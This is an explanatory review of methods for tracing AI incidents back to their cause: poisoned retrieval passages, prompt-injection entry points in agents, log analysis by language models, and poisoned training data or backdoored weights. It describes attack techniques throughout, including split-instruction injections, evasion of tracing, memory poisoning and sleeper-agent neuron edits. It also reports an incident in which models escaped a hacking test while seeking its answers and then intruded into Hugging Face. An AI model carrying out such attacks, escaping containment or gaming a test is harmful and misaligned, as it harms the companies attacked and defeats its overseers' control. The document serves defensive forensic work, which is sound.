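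The second is that a head's attention weights always add up to one, so passages that support the same answer have to share that total. Wang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the weight that any important token can receive. In the extreme case where the head treats *m* tokens identically, none can get more than 1/*m*. An attacker who plants more copies of a passage therefore makes each copy look less important.

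AttnTrace gets around this by repeating the measurement on 30 random subsets, each containing 40 percent of the passages. The final score of passage *p* is

score(p) = 1/30 × the sum of s(p, b) over the 30 subsets

where s(p, b) is the average of the five highest values of a(i) in *p* when the model reads only subset *b*, or zero if *p* isn't in that subset. With the five Harbour Fund passages, each subset would be a pair. D belongs to four of the ten possible pairs and meets E in only one of them, so it usually has no rival for the model's attention.

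The method ranks passages, and the investigator chooses how many to take from the top. Wang and colleagues took the top five. In attacks that planted false facts, 89 to 96 percent of those passages were malicious when the attacker had planted five. When the attacker had planted only three, at most three of the top five, or 60 percent, could be malicious.

Companies that use a commercial model can't normally see its attention weights. AttnTrace can have an open model read the same passages and the commercial model's answer, on the assumption that both models attend to similar parts of the text. For prompt injections that had worked on GPT-5, AttnTrace used a small Llama model and ranked 92 percent of the malicious passages in the top five. Removing those five cut the attack success rate from 60 percent to zero. In another test, GPT-4o-mini reviewed a real research paper that contained a hidden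 instruction to praise it. AttnTrace searched the paper's 18,350 words in 36 seconds and ranked the segment with the instruction first.

To evade AttnTrace, an attacker would need text that controls the model's answer while drawing little of its attention. Wang and colleagues tried to produce such text by optimising 20 extra tokens for both goals, and they made evasion easier by limiting AttnTrace to one layer. AttnTrace still found the malicious passage in every successful attack. The test was small, with 50 questions and one malicious passage among ten benign ones.

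They also tried an attack split into four pieces scattered through the context. Two pieces each hold half of an instruction, and another tells the model to join the halves and respond. The table compares the methods on this attack and two simpler ones, with one dataset per attack. It gives the share of the passages each method picked that were malicious, and the time per case.

| Method | Planted false facts | Prompt injection | Split instruction |
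|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 24% (33 s) | 17% (192 s) | – |
| RAGForensics | 99% (170 s) | 53% (372 s) | 11% (362 s) |
| RAGOrigin | 99% (4 s) | 99% (9 s) | 33% (9 s) |
| AttnTrace | 96% (9 s) | 99% (22 s) | 78% (22 s) |

RAGOrigin matches AttnTrace on the simpler attacks and runs faster. It fails on the split instruction because it scores each passage separately, and each piece has little effect on its own. The comparison somewhat overstates the danger of this attack, since current models mostly resisted it until Wang and colleagues removed the user's own instruction from the input.

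The times for RAGForensics are hard to reconcile with *Who Taught the Lie?*, which reports that RAGForensics takes a similar time to RAGOrigin's two seconds. Running the judgements in parallel or using a faster judge might explain some of the difference. An investigator with thousands of reports to process should measure the speed on their own system.

### RAGCharacter: finding the exact words

A passage in a retrieval store may be a whole page of useful product information with one planted sentence. Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, try to locate that sentence. They call their system, RAGCharacter, black-box because it only queries the model. But it also needs a log of the exact prompt and the position of every passage in it, so in practice the investigator needs grey-box access.

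RAGCharacter begins with a shortcut. It finds the highest-ranked passage that contains the wrong answer, masks those words and replays the prompt. If the wrong answer persists, a narrowing search begins:

1. Mask up to five passages, one at a time, and choose the one whose absence weakens the wrong answer most.
2. Do the same with up to five sentences in that passage.
3. Test up to 12 shorter phrases, from the best two sentences where possible.
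4. Repeatedly halve the best candidate, in at most six steps, and keep the shortest piece whose removal still suppresses the answer.

If the model still gives the same answer, RAGCharacter leaves the mask in place and starts another round, up to three in total. This helps with passages that support each other. In the Harbour Fund case, the first round would mask the claim in D or E, and the second would mask it in the other. Three rounds could be too few if an attacker planted five independent copies.

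Cui and Liu illustrate the search with a system that names Sydney as the capital of Australia. One retrieved passage makes this false claim, while another mentions Sydney only to explain that it is not the capital. A plain text search for "Sydney" matches both passages, but replaying the prompt with a passage masked can distinguish them, because masking the accurate one doesn't remove the wrong answer.

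The tests covered five attacks, six models and two collections. Cui and Liu measured the overlap between the text RAGCharacter marked and the text the attacker planted by dividing the number of characters in both by the number in either. The average was 84 to 97 percent on Natural Questions and 67 to 94 percent on MS-MARCO, a noisier collection of web pages. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin scored below 25 percent, but they flag whole passages, which lowers their score on this measure. Versions adapted to mark shorter stretches scored higher, but still below RAGCharacter.

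There are two reasons to treat RAGCharacter's scores with caution. First, the scores apply to the words it reports as supporting the wrong answer, which it finds mainly by matching the answer's text, and not to the span that the replay search identifies. They therefore give little evidence of how well steps 1 to 4 work. Second, they cover only incidents in which the wrong answer matched a planted one, and real investigators will also get answers that don't. For five of the six models, Cui and Liu couldn't trace 25 to 48 percent of the answers on MS-MARCO to any planted answer.

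None of the five attacks was designed to defeat RAGCharacter. An attacker trying to do so could take the obvious approach of implying the false answer without stating it, for example by calling the capital "the city with the famous opera house". The shortcut would then have nothing to match, and tracing the output would depend entirely on the slower search.

### Influence is not malice

All four systems look for text that influenced the answer, or seems written to do so, but none can establish that somebody planted it to do harm. Suppose the bank's store contains an old leaflet that wrongly describes the Harbour Fund as insured. The employee who wrote it made an honest mistake, since a predecessor of the fund was insured. The assistant repeats the mistake and a customer complains. RAGForensics would probably flag the leaflet, since its judge has to ignore whether the answer is correct. RAGOrigin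 would give the leaflet a high score for the same reasons it would give one to a planted passage. Even the false note about Sydney could be an honest mistake.

The low false positive rates don't show how often this would happen. In the RAGOrigin tests, a language model invented most of the attackers' false answers, so legitimate passages would rarely have supported them. A real document store is a harder test because outdated price lists and superseded policies can support a false answer.

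Both systems from Zhang's group include a check for incidents that aren't attacks. With RAGForensics, the investigator deletes the flagged passages and asks the question again. If the wrong answer persists, the error probably comes from the model itself. With RAGOrigin, the investigator asks the question without any passages to see whether the model still makes the mistake. This check correctly identified 97 percent of errors that occurred without an attack. But neither check would rule out an attack in the leaflet case, because the assistant makes the mistake only when the leaflet is present. The checks distinguish errors in the model from errors in the text, and an error in the text may be an honest mistake.

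As with a suspected backdoor, evidence of malice has to come from another source. Upload records might show that a new account added five near-identical passages in one night, or a passage might open with a customer's question word for word, as in one common poisoning technique. For prompt injection, a detector can help once tracing has narrowed the search, though it won't catch a passage that contains false information but no instructions. Wang and colleagues found that DataSentinel, an existing detector, flagged every long context they gave it, including the clean ones. When they showed it only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, false alarms fell to 6 percent, but it missed up to 21 percent of the attacks.

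Tracing a reported answer won't find planted passages that had no influence on it, such as those the model ignored or those that target questions nobody has asked yet. An investigator who finds one planted passage should therefore check what else came from the same source.

An attacker can also exploit the tracing system by reporting correct answers as wrong. The system would then trace those answers to the bank's accurate documents, and an automatic cleanup would delete them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that RAGOrigin is vulnerable to this attack and recommend that a person verify the results.

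## Finding where an attack entered an AI agent

The bank's assistant also made a transfer that no customer authorised, which it could do because it is an agent. When a chatbot gives a bad answer, the investigator can test everything the model read, passage by passage. An agent may take dozens of steps before it does harm, and each step can bring in new text, such as a web page, an email, the output of a program or a note that the agent saved last week. Any of these could be the entry point, the place where malicious content first got in.

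Agents also leave more evidence. Every tool call has a name, arguments and a result, so the transfer should appear in the agent's records as a call to the payment tool with an account number and an amount. Many agents keep memory between sessions in files or a database. Their actions also leave traces in other systems, so the bank's payment ledger will show the transfer even if an attacker has deleted the agent's records.

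### Which records to keep

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what developers and deploying companies should keep for investigators. The most important item is the activity log, a complete record of what went into and came out of each component. For the model, this means the prompts, any outside text, the reasoning it wrote before acting, and its actions. The log should also cover the scaffolding, the ordinary code that assembles prompts, passes calls to tools and filters the results. If a filter removed an injected instruction before the model received it, that instruction can't have caused the harm, but an investigator would need the filter's log to know this.

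Ezell and colleagues also want the exact model version and settings, a log of changes to the system, and records of each tool. The tool records should include whose credentials the agent used, any errors, and the tool's state before and after, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Activity logs can miss some of this. A log made up of browser snapshots, for instance, may not show what the user or the agent agreed to in a previous session.

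EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed an email with hidden instructions to make the assistant leak confidential data without the user doing anything. Public advisories describe the attack, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from them whether Copilot had confused the hidden commands with the user's requests or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, they would have needed the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning.

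Developers also have to keep logs long enough to investigate an attack. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default storage period that developers can extend for an investigation, and longer storage for agents that do riskier work, such as handling purchases.

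A short retention period is a particular problem when the attacker poisons an agent's memory. Suppose someone gets the bank's assistant to save a false account number in March, and the assistant pays money into that account in May. The May log shows the assistant reading its own memory, which is normal. The message that planted the number is in the March log, which may no longer exist. If the attacker instead edited a document without going through the application, even a complete set of agent logs would not show the edit. The investigator would have to look for it in the records of the system that stores the document.

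### From the log to the line of code

Even a log that survives may be too coarse to identify the entry point. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an incident in GPT-Researcher, an open-source agent that researches a question and writes a report. A user complained that a report on whether Nvidia's share price was rising contained false information, although other tasks had gone well. The agent had used web pages and a knowledge base of stored documents. The analyst had the log and the source code, and considered three explanations: the model had made something up, someone had manipulated the web pages, or someone had poisoned the knowledge base.

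The log contained the question, the research plan, the addresses of the web pages and the requests to the model's provider. Cai and colleagues considered this enough to rule out the first two explanations. An investigator in another case might want more evidence before dismissing the web pages, because a list of addresses doesn't show what the pages contained that day.

The analyst then has to find the function call that brought in the poisoned content. If the application logged that call's arguments, the analyst can tell the user which of perhaps hundreds of files to delete from the knowledge base. If it didn't, the developers at least learn where to add logging.

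To find the call that introduced the untrusted content, the analyst used static taint analysis, which marks data from a chosen source as tainted and follows it from variable to variable without running the program. GPT-Researcher had 1,895 calls that could have introduced such content. The analyst matched log messages, such as "Starting research for", to the lines of code that print them, then discarded calls on program paths that could not lead to those lines, which left 1,518 calls.

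The log removed only a fifth of the candidates because its messages show that the program passed through certain points, and most of the calls are on paths that lead there. The messages don't show what each call does. The attack entered through `loader.load()`, and nothing in that name refers to a knowledge base. To find out what the call was for, the analyst had to trace `loader` back to its definition, read a list of loaders for different file types, and use the name of the surrounding function, `_load_document`, as a clue. Doing this for 1,518 calls would take hours.

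Cai and colleagues built a tool called Origin to supply the missing information about purpose. It groups the program's functions by the information they handle. One group receives input such as the user's request. Another plans and acts, for example by fetching web pages and writing reports. A third recalls information from memory or a knowledge base, and a fourth assembles prompts for the model.

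Origin requires the developer to label the functions that directly access outside sources or the application's own stores. In GPT-Researcher, these were 41 of 607 functions. A language model can draft the labels for a person to check. Origin then follows the data from every candidate call through the program and builds a graph with 7,284 nodes, each representing a variable at a particular place in the code. It carries the labels along this graph, forward from calls that read a source and backward from calls that write to one. Nine rules use the labels to assign each function to a group. For example, a function that reads from the knowledge base belongs to the recall group unless its main job is assembling prompts.

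The analyst can now search by purpose. For the Nvidia report, the first query searched for data that could flow from recall into prompt assembly and then into planning and acting. It returned 2,213 of the 7,284 nodes. The analyst looked through the function names in the relevant groups, chose a likely start and end point, and ran a second query between them. This produced four possible paths and one candidate entry point, the call that loads a knowledge document.

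Cai and colleagues investigated eight incidents across five applications, and the analyst found the correct entry point in all eight. The last column of the table gives the share of the graph that remained after the first query. Some attacks had two phases, planting and use, and needed a pair of queries for each.

| Application | Attack | Entry point | Graph left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher | Prompt injection | Web search result | 36% |
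| GPT-Researcher | Poisoned knowledge base | Loading a document | 30% |
| Quivr | Poisoned memory | Chat message | 8%, 6% |
| Quivr | Poisoned knowledge base | File upload | 16%, 11% |
| Quivr | Injection and poisoned knowledge base | Fetching a web page | 19%, 6% |
| aider | Prompt injection | Reading a code file | 34% |
| MetaGPT | Prompt injection | Reading a specification file | 20% |
| SWE-agent | Prompt injection | Fetching a GitHub issue | 10% |

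The first query therefore cut the number of graph nodes to inspect by 64 to 94 percent. The savings in lines of code or time may be different. Cai and colleagues timed four people on the labelling step but did not compare whole investigations with and without Origin.

The memory attack on Quivr, a conversational assistant, resembles the March and May example. An attacker sent a chat message that the application stored, and the assistant later retrieved it in a conversation with someone else. The analyst traced the storage and retrieval separately and noticed that both used the same database table, `chat_history`. This linked the harmful answer to the call that receives chat messages.

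Three existing taint-analysis tools did much worse on the eight incidents, succeeding once in 24 attempts even though Cai and colleagues gave them the correct start and end points. They failed mostly because they lost track of data when it passed through indirect calls, libraries or databases. Origin also assigns some functions to the wrong groups, with precision and recall ranging from 70 to 88 percent depending on the application. Such an error could make the first query miss the real entry point, although this did not happen in the eight cases. Because Origin never runs the program, its paths show only where data could have gone, and the analyst still needs the log or a replay to confirm the actual path.

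Origin covers only applications whose code determines the order of the steps. Cai and colleagues exclude agents in which the language model decides at each turn which tool to use next, because one can't tell from the source code alone which tool brought in the malicious text. They say most existing applications have a fixed order, but the excluded kind includes popular personal assistants with access to a user's files, email and accounts. SWE-agent contains a loop in which the model chooses the tools, but the entry point and the harmful effect were both outside it.

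### When the model chooses the next step

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined one of these assistants, OpenClaw, which people run on their own machines and instruct through apps such as WhatsApp. They installed it on a virtual machine, performed one action at a time, and compared disk copies from before and after to see which files had changed. They catalogued the traces of normal use and did not investigate an attack.

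The richest source was the session transcript, which contains the user's messages, any reasoning the model's provider released, and every tool call with its arguments and result. For an agent like this, the investigator can start at the harmful action and read backwards to the web page, memory entry or message that seems to have prompted it, and may not need to search the source code for the entry point.

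Some of the evidence is easy to lose or misread. OpenClaw keeps separate runtime logs, which can expose tampering if they list a tool call that is missing from the transcript. But OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours when it starts, so an investigator who restarts the agent could destroy them. Deleted transcripts are easier to recover because OpenClaw only renames the files. Transcripts can also mislead, because when OpenClaw delegates a task to a subagent, the main agent's instructions appear in the subagent's transcript as if a user had written them.

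The exact context is harder to recover because OpenClaw builds each prompt partly from memory and configuration files that change over time, and it doesn't save the assembled prompt. Gruber and Hilgert recommend rebuilding old versions of these files from the agent's recorded reads and edits. This fails if someone changed a file outside the agent, as an attacker with access to the machine might do to poison the agent's memory.

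The model's reasoning is less reliable evidence than it looks. Several providers release only a summary of it, and Gruber and Hilgert cite research showing that models often leave out the cues that influenced their answers. An injected instruction may therefore have affected the model even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

The same request can leave different traces. When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of periodic duties. An investigator who checks only the list of scheduled tasks could miss an instruction that an attacker planted to run later. The researchers therefore sort the evidence into five categories (reasoning, configuration, memory, communication and actions) as a checklist for other agents. They tried the categories on published findings about two other systems, but the only system they examined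 themselves was one version of OpenClaw on Linux.

### Language models as log analysts

Agents can produce far more logs than people can read quickly, so investigators have started giving them to language models. A model may reconstruct events correctly without evidence to support its account, which matters when someone contests the findings.

Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, tested this with 64 recorded actions by agents in a simulated bank. In one case, an agent read a bill containing an account number and then sent money to that account. The agent gave "in-3" as the basis for the payment, and a separate table showed that in-3 meant the bill. The researchers asked two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which earlier record the agent had cited, first without the table and then with it. Without the table, the bill is a reasonable guess,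 but the evidence doesn't establish what in-3 refers to.

In 28 of the 64 cases, the question couldn't be answered without the table. Sonnet gave an unsupported answer in 26 of them, and 22 of those answers matched the full record. Those 22 would have passed an ordinary accuracy test, but an investigator with only the incomplete evidence can't distinguish them from the four that were wrong. Luna did somewhat better, declining to answer in seven cases and giving unsupported answers in the other 21.

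Asking a second model to confirm the answer would not have solved the problem, because the two models made the same lucky guess in 11 cases. Adding the table helped more. Sonnet then gave a correct, supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases and Luna in 21. But over all 64 cases, each model got 15 wrong, while a simple program that matched text and looked up identifiers in the table made no mistakes. Investigators should probably use such a program wherever the question allows it. Both models ran with reasoning mode off, so the results may understate their abilities. Even a supported answer here shows only what the agent cited, which may not be what caused the payment.

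Broader investigations require more judgement. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIABench, a benchmark built from exercises used to train junior security analysts. It has 229 questions about 25 incidents, including ransomware and phishing. The models ran forensic tools themselves and answered the questions in turn. The best of 11 models answered every question correctly in only eight incidents. On memory forensics, Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 87 percent on easy incidents and 33 percent on hard ones. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher. The incidents are also conventional cyberattacks, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a model would recognise a poisoned memory in an AI agent.

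How well a language model analyzes an attack depends heavily on how the investigator prepares the logs. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis*, Cadet, Koh and colleagues (2026) first ran targeted searches for suspicious activity and gave the model only the relevant results. Claude Sonnet 4 then found an average of 94 percent of the expected items in 17 malware incidents. Without this filtering, the logs exceeded what the model could read at once, and the analysis missed all of the attackers' infrastructure. However, the searches were written for known types of attack, so evidence of a new type might never reach the model.

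Injected instructions in an agent's log could also mislead the model analysing it, as poisoned passages misled the judge in RAGForensics.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, responders at Hugging Face used language models to investigate a real intrusion. An AI agent had attacked a company, not a model, but the way the responders analysed the logs is relevant here.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines, then stole credentials and moved into several internal systems. The responders used language models to help analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days, but gives no error rate for it.

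The responders first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The logs were full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before an incident. The advice seems equally useful for attacks on models, since an investigator with a collection of jailbreaks could easily trigger the same filters.

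Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, explains in an article for the security training organisation SANS that the attacking agents made the evidence confusing by leaving long monologues and pieces of benchmark code among the logs. The code was so hard to tell apart from rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence, that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Lee considers this safer than relying on a reconstruction of the attack that might be partly wrong.

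Hugging Face could reconstruct what the agents had done on its machines, but the logs did not show which model was running them. It still didn't know when it published its disclosure on 16 July. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models had been involved. They had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and, according to Lee, were looking for the test's answers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype.

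## Tracing a harmful output to poisoned training data

If neither the retrieved passages nor the agent's logs explain a harmful output, the cause may be in the training data. In the bank's case, only the developer can inspect that data. It has the model, the fine-tuning examples and a recorded failure, such as a recommendation of the fraudulent product, and must find the examples that caused it. To test the effect of deleting a training example, the developer has to retrain the model, which isn't necessary when deleting a retrieved passage.

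### Estimating influence

Researchers therefore try to estimate what retraining would show. The influence of a training example *z* on an observed failure *x* is

influence(z, x) = loss on x after training without z − loss on x after training on everything

Here *x* is the input together with the wrong output, and the loss is a number that gets smaller as the model finds that output more likely. If leaving out *z* raises the loss, then *z* helped to cause the failure. A standard approximation, which Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) review in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, avoids the retraining:

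influence(z, x) ≈ 1/n × g(x)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(z)

There are *n* training examples. The gradient *g* lists how much the loss on an example would change with a small change in each weight. The Hessian, *H*, describes how the gradients change as the weights change, averaged over the training data. Roughly, *z* gets a high score if training on it changed the weights in a way that made the failure more likely.

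The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it, but neither is true of large neural networks. *H* also has an entry for every pair of weights, or a billion billion entries for a billion weights, so software has to approximate it too. And the formula estimates the effect of removing one example, while poisoned examples usually work as a group. If one of 500 poisoned pictures is removed, the other 499 still cause the harmful output, just as passage E made up for the removal of passage D in the Harbour Fund case.

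In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) ran into these problems when they tested the formula. On a simple backdoor in a small image classifier, both the formula's precision (the share of flagged examples that were poisoned) and its recall (the share of poisoned examples that it flagged) were below 69 percent. On ImageNet, with 1.3 million images, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four GPUs.

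### Poison Forensics: ruling out the innocent

Shan and colleagues' method, Poison Forensics, discards large groups of training examples that didn't contribute to the attack until only the poison is left, rather than scoring examples individually. It needs the model, all the training data and one misclassified input, and it assumes that the attacker poisoned no more than half of the data.

1. Compute a gradient for every training example, using an answer that gives each class equal probability in place of the true label. This approximates how the model would change if it had learned nothing from that example. The method uses only the last layer, and for large models a random 1 percent of that layer's weights is enough.
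2. Sort the examples into two clusters with similar gradients.
3. For each cluster, make a copy of the model that has approximately forgotten it. A short round of extra training teaches the copy to give every class equal probability on that cluster and to keep its answers on everything else.
4. Give the copy the input from the incident. If the attacker's answer has not become less likely, drop the cluster as innocent.
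5. Split the remaining examples again, and stop when there is nothing more to drop.

Step 4 works because innocent examples dilute the poison, so removing their influence should leave the attack as strong as before or stronger. In one backdoored classifier, the loss on the attacker's answer was 0.09. It fell to 0.02 after unlearning an innocent cluster and rose to 6.91 after unlearning a poisoned one.

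The tests covered six attacks, with 1,000 incidents for each combination of attack and dataset. In the last three attacks in the table, the poisoned examples keep their correct labels, so a person checking the data would probably notice nothing wrong.

| Attack | What the attacker plants | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Mislabelled images with a yellow square | 99.1–99.5% | 98.9–99.1% |
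| Trojan | Mislabelled faces with an optimised pattern | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Physical backdoor | Mislabelled photos of people in certain glasses | 99.5% | 97.1% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Images altered to surround one target image in the model's internal representation | 98.4–99.3% | 96.8–97.4% |
| Witches' Brew | Images altered so that their gradients match the target's | 99.1–99.7% | 96.8–97.9% |
| Malware backdoor | Program files with 128 features set to chosen values | 99.2% | 98.2% |

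The poison that the method missed was mostly ineffective. When Shan and colleagues left out the missed photographs and repeated the glasses attack, its success rate fell by 0.08 percent, compared with 1.02 percent when they left out the same number of poisoned photographs at random. The method also raised no false alarms on ordinary mistakes or adversarial examples. In those cases, forgetting either cluster disturbs the wrong answer, so the method can't drop either one.

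Shan and colleagues then attacked their own system, assuming an attacker who knew how it worked and could read all the training data. They moved the poison closer to clean examples, filled the gap between the two with harmless "helper" images, split the poison into two groups, and put two triggers into one input. In the detailed results, the helper images hurt the tracing most. With 10,000 of them, precision on the Trojan attack fell from 99.8 to 94.1 percent. (The paper's overview gives the worst loss as under 4 percent, which doesn't match its table.) But the attack success rate also fell, from 99.8 to 21 percent, so the helper images weakened the attack far more than the tracing.

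I would expect trouble sooner from step 3.

The copy only approximates a model that was never trained on the cluster, and Pawelczyk (2024) concludes in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* that such forgetting techniques currently offer little benefit over retraining. If the copy keeps the backdoor after forgetting the poison, the test will wrongly rule out the poisoned cluster. The jump from 0.09 to 6.91 shows that this did not happen in Shan and colleagues' classifier, but an investigator with a different kind of model would have to check.

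### GAS: correcting the scores

Hammoudeh and Lowd kept the idea of scoring each example and investigated why the scores were so poor. They trained a classifier on 10,000 pictures of frogs and airplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". The model always classified a new zero as "airplane", but its guesses were close to random when the zeros were left out of training, so the zeros were clearly responsible. None of the existing estimators consistently ranked the zeros among the five most influential examples, and the formula above ranked pictures of frogs highest.

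The zeros were easy to learn, so the network's loss on them quickly became tiny, often thousands of times smaller than its loss on the other pictures. A tiny loss gives a tiny gradient, and the estimators multiply by the gradient, so their estimates for the zeros were also small. The same happens with backdoors, because a trigger is usually a simple pattern that a model learns quickly.

GAS, short for gradient aggregated similarity, compares only the directions of the gradients and ignores their size:

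GAS(z, x) = the sum over checkpoints t of (r(t) / b) × cos(g(z, t), g(x, t))

Here *r*(*t*) is the size of the training step at saved checkpoint *t*, and *b* is the number of examples per step. The cosine is 1 if two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Using several checkpoints helps because poison that looks unimportant in the finished model may have had a large effect early in training.

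GAS identified the poison almost perfectly in a backdoor attack on a speech-recognition model and in an attack on a text classifier, where 50 of more than 67,000 training sentences were poisoned. It found most of the poison in two attacks on image classifiers. Unlike Poison Forensics, GAS needs no forgetting step, but it works only if the developer kept checkpoints from training.

The scores can also help find other targeted inputs. A targeted input has unusually many highly influential training examples, compared with an ordinary input, whose training examples mostly have weak influence. Hammoudeh and Lowd use this difference to search a set of inputs for unreported targets.

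### Data that stays with many participants

In federated learning, participants such as hospitals or phone owners train one model together without sharing their data. Each participant trains a copy on its own data and sends the resulting change in the weights to a server, which combines the changes and starts another round. The investigator can't examine the training examples, and so has to find the participants who sent poisoned changes.

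*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents FLForensics, a method for identifying the participants who poisoned a model. Every few training rounds, the server saves the model and each participant's changes to it. After an incident, the server adds up how far each participant's changes pushed the model toward the wrong answer.

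Using this score alone would flag some honest participants as attackers. Suppose an attacker makes the model label any picture with a certain trigger as a bird. An honest participant with a collection of bird photographs also pushes the model toward answering "bird". FLForensics therefore computes a second score using a different input labelled "bird", such as random noise. The honest participant's changes make "bird" more likely for this input too, whereas the attacker's changes mainly affect pictures with the trigger. FLForensics groups participants by their two scores and flags groups with a high first score and a comparatively low second one.

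FLForensics classified 95 to 100 percent of participants correctly in 15 combinations of dataset and attack, with a fifth of the participants malicious. Attackers can partly evade detection by behaving honestly most of the time. When malicious participants attacked in each round with a probability of 20 percent, FLForensics missed 35 percent of them. The attack then had a success rate of 20 percent, which Jia and colleagues consider weak, though it might be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

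Storage is a bigger obstacle for large models. The saved records took up to 22 gigabytes for small image and text classifiers, and their size grows in proportion to the number of weights. For a model with a billion weights, 100 participants and 150 saved rounds, the records would take about 30 terabytes at two bytes per number.

The second score also matters for ordinary training. Jia and colleagues built a set of about 20,000 images with some classes much larger than others, poisoned a tenth of it, and made one of the large classes the attacker's target. Poison Forensics found all the poison but also flagged 19 percent of the clean images. So did a method based on GAS, although Jia and colleagues had to add their own step for deciding which images to flag from its scores, which may partly explain the false alarms. Because there were nine clean images for every poisoned one, over 60 percent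 of the flagged images were clean. An adapted version of FLForensics flagged less than 1 percent of the clean images. Real training data is rarely balanced, so the precision figures in the table above are probably too optimistic.

*UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) covers a related arrangement in which data owners send their data to several servers in a form that no single server can read. An earlier method, Camel, makes the model forget one owner's data at a time and checks whether the failure goes away. This can miss the source when two owners have the same poison, because the failure remains after either owner's data is forgotten. UTrace instead uses GAS scores, which don't depend on how many copies of an example exist. It scores each owner by averaging only their few highest-scoring examples, because a handful of poisoned examples would barely change an average that included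 thousands of clean ones.

### Poisoned coding agents

Most of these experiments concern classifiers that choose from a short list of labels, but a poisoned coding agent can do more damage. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study from November, describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can hijack coding agents and lead to remote code execution, in which the attacker's commands run on the victim's machine. The attack happens through post-training, when a developer turns a general model into a useful agent, often with data or models from elsewhere.

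A company that downloaded a poisoned dataset can search it, but one that downloaded a poisoned checkpoint rarely has its training data. There may be no poisoned data to find, because an attacker can also edit the weights directly. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes turning a capable agent model into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. Only examining the weights could reveal such edits, and Microsoft found that leading AI agents can identify them.

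Post-training datasets are fairly small. *Kerkoporta* (2026), which plants backdoors in coding agents, starts with about 15,000 coding tasks, fewer examples than GAS scored in its text experiment. But its second phase is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. To trace behaviour learned that way, an investigator would need the list of tasks, the saved attempts and the program that scored them.

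### Searching billions of documents

The search is much harder if the poison entered during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from text collected mostly from the web. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors that reach agents this way, including one that leads to remote code execution.

An attacker doesn't need to poison much of a model's training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on text that included planted documents, in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the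 smallest. The behaviour was simple and harmless, and a more complicated one might take more documents. But if the number needed stays roughly constant, poisoned documents make up a smaller share of the text as training sets grow.

Methods that flag individual examples have trouble when poison is rare. In its test on 50,000 small images, a tenth of them poisoned, Poison Forensics wrongly flagged roughly one clean image in 1,800. At the same rate, a search through a billion documents would flag about 550,000 clean documents along with the 250 poisoned ones. The method's forgetting step would also require extra training on the whole collection for each cluster. However, Rose and colleagues argue that when there is little poison, each piece must have a stronger effect and should therefore stand out more.

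Researchers have scaled up influence methods, though mainly for purposes other than finding poison. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched more than 160 billion tokens of training text for the sources of facts that a model with 8 billion weights could reproduce. Ordinary text search was still better than their influence method at finding passages that stated the fact. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, covers trillions of tokens by looking only for word-for-word matches with the model's output. It could find poison that the model had copied, but not a document that caused the behaviour without sharing the output's wording.

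An investigator would do better to narrow the search before estimating the influence of any training document. If the attack used a trigger, the recorded input must contain it, and in an attack like Souly and colleagues', a text search for the right phrase would find every poisoned document. If saved checkpoints show roughly when the behaviour appeared, the documents used in training around then are the obvious place to start, provided that the developer recorded their order. Poisoned documents from earlier in training may also have contributed, so finding none in that period wouldn't show that the rest of the data is clean.

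### When the data no longer exists

Developers sometimes delete training data because a contract or a privacy law requires it. Downloading the data again may not recover the poisoned text, since the attacker could have restored the original web pages.

UTrace can still trace an incident if the developer prepared for it during training. At chosen checkpoints, it computes each training example's gradient for the model's last one or two layers and multiplies it by a random matrix. This compresses the gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, called a sketch, while approximately preserving the similarity between gradients. After an incident, Rose and colleagues compute the gradient of the failure, compress it with the same matrix, and compare the result with the stored sketches.

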